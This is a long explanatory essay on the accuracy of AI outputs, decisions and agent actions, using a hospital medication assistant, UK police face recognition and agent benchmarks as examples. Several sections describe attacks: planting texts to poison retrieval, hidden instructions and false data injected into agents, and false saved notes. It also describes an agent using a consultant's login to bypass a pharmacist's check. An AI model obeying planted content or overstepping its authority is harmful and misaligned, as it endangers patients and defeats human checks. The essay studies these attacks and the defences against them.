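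These attacks build on PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The researchers planted five texts for each question they targeted, in collections of millions of documents, and got the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. In the simplest version, which an attacker can carry out without knowing anything about the retrieval software, the planted text is the question followed by a passage that supports the false answer.

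Five texts are far fewer than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor through training data, and they take effect as soon as the system indexes them. The hospital can usually undo the damage by deleting them. But deletion isn't enough if the assistant has already copied the false claim into patients' summaries, because later searches will retrieve those summaries as though they were independent sources.

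### Propaganda sites and data voids

Whether anyone does this successfully on the open web is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a group of pro-Kremlin websites known as the Pravda network. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network at about 150 sites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one site. Researchers who had studied the network argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that its intended audience may be AI systems, and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

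NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. It also objects that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and did not separate answers that repeated a false claim from answers that identified it as disinformation.

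In that study, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025. They ran each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the citation to support disinformation. All 34 came from prompts about narrow claims that reputable media had hardly covered. The researchers therefore blame *data voids*, topics on which a search finds little reliable information.

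The two headline rates are not comparable. Only five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard, and three others should have been easy because they concerned falsehoods that the press had widely debunked. The sample is also smaller than it looks, since the 416 answers were to only 13 prompts and are weak evidence of how the chatbots would answer others. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so its rate was much higher than the 8% average.

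The study's test between the two explanations is also weak. It assumes that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations for all kinds of prompts. But poisoning retrieval would work best on topics with little competition, so a deliberate campaign would leave the same pattern as a data void that nobody had planned to exploit. The researchers accept that people can create data voids artificially. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research in which data voids are the suspected target of such campaigns.

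The evidence suggests that chatbots are more likely to get the Pravda network's claims from search results than from training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "the retrieved data" of chatbots. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page probably found it in a search. Neither audit shows that the network's articles changed a model's parameters.

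### Defences and their limits

The hospital can restrict retrieval to vetted sources, such as a national drug guide and its own guidelines. This shuts out propaganda sites and most planted pages. It doesn't shut out a false letter from a visitor, because letters belong in the patient's file, and it doesn't correct an outdated approved drug list. A small library also has its own data voids. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

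Another defence has the model answer from each fetched document separately, then uses ordinary software to combine the answers. This limits the influence of any one document. Normally the model reads all the documents together, so a hidden instruction in one can make it ignore the others. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites work that gives a mathematical guarantee for this kind of retrieval.

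Suppose the system fetches ten documents about amoxicillin, and eight lead to "unsafe" and two to "safe". Each planted document can displace a genuine one and change its vote from "unsafe" to "safe". Two planted documents reduce the majority to 6–4, and three produce a tie. The arithmetic is the same as for models trained on separate parts of a dataset, but the attack is easier here because the attacker can write every document to match the same question, so ten planted documents might take all ten places.

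Voting also suits some questions better than others. A patient's file may mention an allergy in one letter but not in the other nine documents. If the system counts those nine as votes for "no allergy", it will miss the allergy. If it leaves them out of the vote, a single false letter can decide the answer. Some answers also require combining information from two documents, such as a dose per kilogram from the guideline and a weight from the ward chart.

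In claim-by-claim checking, a checker splits the finished summary into separate claims, looks for a passage that supports each one, and flags those without support. This is useful because errors accumulate in long texts. If a summary has 20 claims and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only about 67% of such summaries are free of errors.

Language models often do this checking, and they make mistakes too. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models for false statements about his own biography, and also tested models as judges. The best judges scored 0.93 at spotting known hallucinations, where 1 means flagging every false statement and nothing else. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one man's life. In the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai and colleagues warn that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers even in mathematics. A check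 against the allergy record also tests only faithfulness to that record, and an attacker who can poison the reference documents can mislead the checker as well. A summary that leaves out the allergy may contain no false claim for the checker to flag.

Abstention helps when the system can tell that it is unsure. The check in the SimpleQA experiment detects uncertainty by asking each question twice, so it misses errors that the model makes every time, such as reading a blank field as "no drug allergies". Abstention can also make a system too cautious. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from giving unsupported answers in a 50-item test, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. According to *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), any computable system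 that has to answer every question in certain formal domains must sometimes be wrong, so avoiding all errors there means leaving some questions unanswered.

An attacker can exploit the assistant's caution by planting documents that contradict the true ones, so that it declines to answer. This does less damage if the assistant explains why it declined. It can support and cite statements such as "the allergy field is blank" or "two letters conflict on penicillin", and the nurse then knows what to ask the patient.

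## Accuracy of decisions

A nurse who learns that two letters conflict on penicillin still has to choose a drug for tonight. Her colleagues can later judge that choice by its *outcome*, which makes it correct if the patient did well on the drug, or by its *justification*, which makes it correct if it was the best option given the evidence she had and how good or bad each possible result would be.

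Judging a decision by its outcome can give a very different result from judging it by how it was made, as penicillin allergies show. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that about 10% of American patients report a penicillin allergy, but that less than 1% of the population is truly allergic. An assistant that ignored every recorded penicillin allergy would therefore do no harm in roughly nine cases out of ten. Its outcomes would look fairly good, but no sensible doctor would defend it, because another antibiotic is usually available and the tenth patient might die. A doctor who prescribes penicillin after careful checks has decided well even if the patient turns out to be one of the few who react.

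Outcomes are a good measure of a system over thousands of decisions, because luck mostly averages out, but a poor measure of a single decision. Reviewing only the reasoning behind a decision can miss an attack. If a visitor's false letter convinces an AI assistant that a patient with a penicillin allergy has no allergies, choosing penicillin may be justified by the evidence the assistant had and still be disastrous.

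### Counting errors

Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients for a blood infection that 1% of them have. It raises an alarm for 95% of the infected patients, which is its *sensitivity*, and correctly stays silent for 95% of the others, which is its *specificity*. A table that sets decisions against the truth is called a *confusion matrix*:

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 |
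| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 |

The model correctly classifies 9,500 of 10,000 patients, so its accuracy in the everyday sense is 95%. A program that always outputs "no infection" correctly classifies 9,900 of them, or 99%, but misses all 100 infected patients.

The nurses who answer the alarms will care about *precision*, the share of alarms that are right. Here it is only 95 of 590, or about 16%. Precision is low because healthy patients outnumber infected ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. On a ward where 20% of patients are infected, the same model would raise 1,900 true alarms and 400 false ones per 10,000 patients, and 83% of alarms would be right. A hospital therefore learns very little from a supplier's precision figure unless the supplier also gives the *base rate*, the share of cases that really have the condition.

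### Costs and thresholds

Most models produce a score, and somebody chooses how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. Suppose the hospital can choose between the setting above and a stricter one with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The table shows the total harm from each setting, with one false alarm as the unit, first if a missed infection is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and then if it is five times as bad.

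| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 50 | Cost if a miss counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 5 | 495 | 745 | 520 |
| Stricter threshold | 20 | 99 | 1,099 | 199 |
| Always "no infection" | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 |

If a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, the original threshold is best. If it counts only five times as much, the original threshold is worse than not screening at all. The right ratio depends on how the hospital weighs a missed infection against a wasted hour and an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so engineers can't find it by testing the model.

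When the model's score is a probability *p*, the best threshold follows from the costs. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if

*p* × (cost of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

With a ratio of 50 to 1, that means any *p* above 1/51, or about 2%.

This rule needs a calibrated model. If a model outputs 1% for a group of patients of whom 4% are infected, the alarm misses patients it should flag. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that neural networks were often overconfident, and that dividing a network's raw scores by one number, chosen on separate data, fixed much of the problem. This correction leaves the network's top answer unchanged, so it improves the stated confidence but not the answers. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A model that outputs 1% for every patient in the example is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding whom to flag because it gives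 every patient the same number.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a model estimates whether a chest infection is bacterial, viral or fungal, and the hospital wants the set to include the true cause for at least 90% of patients. The usual procedure is:

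1. Take 999 past patients whose true cause is known and whose data the model did not train on.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A high value means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort these values and note the 900th smallest, which might be 0.7.
4. For a new patient, list every cause whose value would be 0.7 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 0.3.

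One patient's list may be "bacterial" and another's "bacterial or viral". The guarantee comes from counting. If the new patient resembles the past ones, her value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. In general, for *n* past cases and an allowed error rate α, the cut-off is the value with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and

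P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces longer lists, which leave more of the decision to the doctor. The argument does require *exchangeability*, which means that the past patients and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new strain of virus breaks that assumption, and so does an attacker who picks an input because the model gets it wrong.

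The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If the sets are right for 94% of adults and 54% of children, and children are a tenth of the patients, overall coverage is 90%. The hospital can run the procedure separately for children if it has enough past cases involving children.

### Missing reference values

All of these measures compare decisions with the truth, which is often unknown. Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 loan applicants and 570 of them repay. The model was right about 95% of the people it accepted, but nobody can observe whether the 400 it rejected would have repaid. Its accuracy across all applicants could be anywhere from 57%, if all 400 would have repaid, to 97%, if none would have.

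The *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes are observed, is part of the reason penicillin allergy records are so unreliable. A patient with an allergy on file gets a different drug, so no doctor finds out whether she would have tolerated penicillin. A model trained on such records will repeat the old decisions and appear to be right.

A bank can learn more by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. This costs money, and a hospital could not ethically do the same with penicillin outside a supervised test. Another method compares strict and lenient loan officers. If the bank assigns cases to them at random, the lenient officers' extra approvals show how some of the strict officers' rejected applicants would have turned out. This method gives no information about applicants whom every officer rejects.

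Decisions can be checked against experts' judgments instead of outcomes, but experts disagree. In 2015 Joann Elmore and colleagues had 115 American pathologists interpret breast biopsies that a panel of three specialists had already classified. The pathologists matched the panel's consensus 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a condition between benign and cancerous. A model that also matches the panel in about half of the atypia cases may be poor or about as good as a practising pathologist, and the score alone can't show which of its disagreements with the panel are mistakes.

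### Police face recognition in the UK

British police forces make such decisions on a large scale. In a *retrospective* search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, and an algorithm made by Cognitec compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an official test, forces run about 25,000 searches a month over about 19 million images. The algorithm gives each photograph a similarity score, and the officer sees only candidates whose scores reach a threshold.

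The National Physical Laboratory's test, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The hit rate below is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person. The other columns give the false positive rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that returned somebody.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
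|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The strictest threshold, 0.90, removes the false matches but not the difference between groups. The algorithm found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black volunteers. The test conditions were also favourable, because the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and the real database is about a hundred times larger, which makes chance resemblances much more likely.

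A false match harms the person in the database who becomes a suspect, not the unknown person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the demographic mix of these suspects if searches followed police arrest numbers, and noted that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but the bias remains large. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top false candidates, although they account for about 1% of the arrests used in the estimate. White men, with 69% of the arrests, would be 29% of the candidates.

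The threshold the police use is not public. The Home Office gives a hit rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's figures, hit rates that high appear only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for a person who is not in the database still return somebody. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs raised the threshold in late 2024 after learning of the bias. The chiefs reversed the decision about a month later because the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

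That fall is hard to interpret. Even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the true matches on the volunteers' pictures. A loss of three quarters of all potential matches therefore means that real pictures score much lower, or that many of the lost matches were false, or both. The forces described the lost matches as "investigative leads", but a lead is useful only if it points to the right person. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that a 2026 inspection could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. A replacement algorithm has done better in independent tests, and the government plans to offer it to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

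*Live* face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, illustrates base rates. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, but the force also quotes a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is their share of the more than three million faces scanned. Eight of the ten involved Black people, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant.

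The British Transport Police had a very different result at London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the technology, puts it at over 330,000 faces, no correct alerts and one false one. One in 330,000 is also about 0.0003%. With the same rate of false alerts per face, 99.5% of alerts were right in one operation and none in the other, presumably because few people on the watchlist used those stations. (A single alert is of course thin evidence for any rate.)

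Neither operation shows how many wanted people the cameras missed. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that on one day in December 2025, cameras in the city centre scanned 34,400 faces and raised 11 alerts, 10 of which officers confirmed as true. The register has columns for true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but none for people on the watchlist who walked past undetected, so the police know the system's precision but can only guess its sensitivity.

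### How adversarial examples work

A person can evade or cause a face recognition match by altering what the camera captures. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition model identify the wearer as someone else. An adversarial example like this differs from a false letter because the picture still contains enough evidence for the right answer, but the model misclassifies it.

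A model is easy to mislead in this way because it adds up many inputs. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. If the typical weight has a size of 0.01, and the attacker shifts every number by 8/255 (8 of the 255 brightness levels) in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by

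3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Each change is hard to see, but together the changes can outweigh the real evidence for a cat. Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the model can compute its *gradient*, which shows how much each input number affects the error. The *fast gradient sign method*, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, shifts every number by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the error. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

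The best-tested defence is *adversarial training*. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current model, finds altered pictures it gets wrong, and trains it on those pictures with their correct labels. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* concluded in 2020 that attackers who adapt might get round any single published defence, and recommended combining several. Adversarial training has withstood attacks better than most defences, but it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

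### Robust accuracy and its price

*Robust accuracy* is worst-case accuracy with a stated limit on how far the attacker may change the input. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a fixed set of strong attacks. Its best-known test uses small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, and lets the attacker shift each colour value in a picture by up to 8/255 of its range. An ordinary network on the leaderboard gets 94.8% of the unaltered pictures right and 0% of the attacked ones. A model that Brian Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 got 93.7% of the unaltered pictures and 73.7% of the attacked ones right, a record for robust accuracy at the time. It was less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best networks trained without regard to attack, which can exceed 99%.

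Researchers disagree about whether some such price is unavoidable. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case where it is. One feature of the input agrees with the right answer 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. Many other features are each only weakly informative, but together they give the right answer almost always, and a small shift in each one makes them all point the wrong way. To be right in the 5% of cases where the strong feature misleads, a model has to trust the weak ones over it, and this puts the attacker in control. They proved that a model with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

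δ × *p*/(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the reliability of the strong feature. With *p* = 0.95, a model that is right 99% of the time keeps at most 19% under attack. A model that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both.

Real pictures may not be like this. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distance between pictures from different categories. In the collection that RobustBench uses, the closest pair differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the attacker's limit of 0.031. The attacker therefore can't turn one of these pictures into another from a different category, and some rule must classify them all correctly with and without an attack. But that rule could work by memorising the pictures, and nobody has found a way to train a model that does as well on new ones.

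Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy on this test would level off near 90% however large the models became, and that people would do no better, because some attacked pictures no longer show the original object. In those cases, the model's answer counts as an error only because the reference label is wrong. The trade-off therefore looks real for models that developers can train today, but the evidence that it is unavoidable comes mostly from artificial examples.

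### Randomised smoothing

Leaderboard scores show that known attacks failed, and a better attack may succeed tomorrow. *Randomised smoothing*, in the form that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, proves that no attack within a certain distance can change the answer:

1. Make a noisy copy of the picture by adding a random amount to every number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
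2. Have the model classify the copy.
3. Repeat this many times, perhaps 100,000, and give the most frequent class, A, as the answer.
4. Estimate *p*_A, the probability that a noisy copy comes out as A, and *p*_B, the probability of the runner-up, B. To be cautious, use a low estimate for *p*_A and a high one for *p*_B.
5. Compute the radius

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. The answer is the same for every picture within distance *R* of the original. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

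The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original picture and those of the altered one. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance *r*, then even with the arrangement of classes that suits him best, the probability of A falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ), while that of B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/σ). The two are equal when *r* = *R*, so A is still the most probable class at any shorter distance.

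If σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the matching points on the normal curve are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. For the small pictures above, the certificate then covers a change of 0.64 to a single number, or a change of about three brightness levels to all 3,072 numbers. The attack on RobustBench can shift every number by eight levels, a distance of 1.74, which is far outside the certificate. Adding more noise increases σ but also makes the copies harder to recognise, so *p*_A falls.

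On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

Like the certificate for models trained on separate parts of a dataset, this one guarantees that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. It also does not cover attacks that change the picture greatly by this measure but barely affect how people see it, such as a rotation of a few degrees or a sticker. Certifying one picture takes thousands of runs of the model, which may be acceptable for an X-ray but not for a camera that scans 34,400 faces in an afternoon.

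### Human review

The usual remedy for these errors is to have a person check the decision. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, perhaps because those people could tell when to ignore the AI.

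Reviewers are least accurate when the AI system is wrong, which is when the hospital needs them to catch its errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced readers rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a smaller effect among doctors who had taken a course on AI and were given advice from a language model. Doctors who saw error-free advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%.

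Errors were far more common in these experiments than they are in a good system, and readers who meet an error in one case out of a hundred may be even less alert. But AI support can also work well in real use. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the standard practice of two readers, and read 44% fewer images. The AI system also sorted the mammograms by risk, so that two radiologists read the riskiest ones and one read the rest.

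Face recognition matches are harder to review. The algorithm picks the most similar faces out of 19 million, so its false candidates are the strangers a person is most likely to mistake for the suspect. Comparing the two pictures again adds little independent evidence. An alibi or a phone record adds much more, and police policy requires officers to look for such corroboration before they act. Biometric Update reports that investigators did not always do so.

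Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes a man whom Thames Valley Police arrested after a false match. The force acknowledged that bias in the technology may have been responsible, but denied racial profiling, arguing that officers had assessed the images themselves. Those officers evidently missed the error. It is unclear how often officers catch such errors, because many forces do not audit 1% of their search records as they are supposed to. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that seven forces had not appointed an auditor, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

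## Accuracy of actions taken by AI agents

An AI agent's action is accurate if it does what the user asked, to the right object, with the right values, within the authority the user gave, and without effects nobody asked for. An agent can act on its own output immediately, before anyone checks it, whereas a false match on a police computer does little harm until an officer acts on it.

Suppose a doctor asks the medication assistant to order amoxicillin for the patient in bed 12, at 500 mg three times a day. The patient has no allergies and the choice is sound, but the assistant can still place the order incorrectly.

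| What the assistant does | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Orders the drug for the patient in bed 21 | Object |
| Orders 5,000 mg per dose | Value |
| Places the order twice | Unrequested effect |
| Uses a consultant's login to skip the pharmacist's check | Authority |

The order for bed 21 has the right drug and dose, so it would pass a check that covered only those. Each of the duplicate orders would also be accurate on its own, so whether an action is accurate depends partly on what has already happened. Duplicates can arise when the pharmacy's software is slow to reply and the assistant tries again.

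The order under the consultant's login is a harder case because the patient gets the right drug. It is arguably still inaccurate, and not only improper, because the doctor asked for an order that goes through the hospital's usual checks. An assistant that skips the pharmacist may also skip her when she would have stopped the order.

The doctor's request is the reference value for the assistant's action. If she names the wrong drug and the assistant orders it, the action is accurate even though the decision was bad. If she asks for "the dose in our guideline", the right value is the dose in the real guideline, so an assistant that copies the dose from a forged guideline gets the value wrong.

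### Scoring by the final state

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, score an agent by what it leaves behind. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent talks to the customer and uses software tools to read and change a shop's database. At the end, a program compares the database with a goal state that people prepared in advance:

score = (1 if the database matches, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave the customer the required facts, otherwise 0).

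Each task is written so that only one final database is correct, so the agent can look things up in any order and word its replies freely. Comparing the agent's final database with the correct one catches a return on the wrong order, a wrong refund or a duplicate.

It doesn't detect whether the agent broke a rule while completing the task. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could process the return without the customer confirmation that the shop's rules require and still get full marks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) says that another benchmark, ToolSandbox, also checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events. That would catch the borrowed login if someone had listed it as forbidden.

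*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In some tasks, the right response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged.

Later benchmarks have mostly kept the method and widened the range of tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes how τ²-bench adds technical support for telephone customers, who can change settings themselves. *When Interfaces Speak* introduces a test with 1,000 tasks in ten domains, which still requires an exact match with the goal state. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human users, so a good score may not carry over to a hospital ward.

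### Succeeding every time

A single success is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent tries at a task, averaged over tasks. If it succeeded in *c* of *n* recorded tries at one task, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tries out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain no failure.

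An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If its chance of success varies between tasks but still averages 90%, its pass^8 is higher. The maximum is 90%, which it reaches if it always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest.

Real agents fail partly at random and partly because some tasks are harder for them than others. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its tries at the retail tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight tries at a task, would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured roughly 25%, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. A hospital can withhold tasks from an agent that nearly always fails them, but it can't predict failures that happen at random.

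Attempts at a benchmark task are close to independent because each starts from the same database, but orders in a hospital can share a cause of error. If a patient's record has the wrong weight, every dose that depends on weight will be wrong. If 10% of orders are wrong and the errors are independent, all the orders in a set of eight would be wrong in one set in 100 million. If a single shared cause produced all the errors, all eight would be wrong in one set in ten.

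In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

The twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, so the measure means little without the success rate.

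Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when the researchers made their tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

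Five runs are too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent with a 90% chance of success will pass all five about 59% of the time and appear perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also relied on a language model to judge rule violations and used only one kind of agent software for each benchmark. They excluded safety from their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

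### How false content becomes a wrong action

None of those tests involved an attacker. An agent chooses each tool call (a command to other software) based on everything it has read so far, so an instruction hidden in a letter can make it take an action. The prompt injection in the visitor's white text only produced a false summary, but with access to the pharmacy's software, the same assistant could place a false order.

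An attacker can also supply false data without giving any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that plant text imitating trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of an earlier step. The agent carries on with the user's task but uses the attacker's values. Against leading defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while planted data succeeded in up to 50%. Those defences mainly keep the model from treating data as an instruction, and a false author's name isn't an instruction. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were vulnerable, and all three companies acknowledged the reports.

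Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a false note can remain after its source is deleted. For example, the assistant might read a forged letter in March, save the note "this ward gives double doses", and in June apply it to patients whom the letter never mentioned. Deleting the letter won't remove the note, which the assistant wrote in its own words. The hospital can limit the damage by storing each note with its source and date, and by treating notes based on outside text as untrusted.

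### Separating instructions from content

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text but has no tools. It stores its answer under a name such as "email summary 1", which the privileged model can pass on without seeing the contents.

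This arrangement has a gap, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can redirect the document to himself. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in March 2025, addresses this by tracking where each value came from:

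1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program.
2. An interpreter runs the program, and asks the quarantined model whenever a step needs something from outside text.
3. The interpreter attaches a record of origin to every value. A value derived from others inherits their origins.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, an email may go to a trusted address without further questions, but an address from an unknown source needs the user's approval.

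A letter can't make this agent cancel another drug, because the program has no such step.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time. FIDES labels every value as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted. It keeps untrusted values in storage, so the planning model can refer to them without reading them. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body.

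Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software, plus a set of attacks. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The percentages are the share of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
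| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policy checks stopped the attacks but cut the basic agent's average score across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised it to 50%. Many of its failures were by design, because some banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

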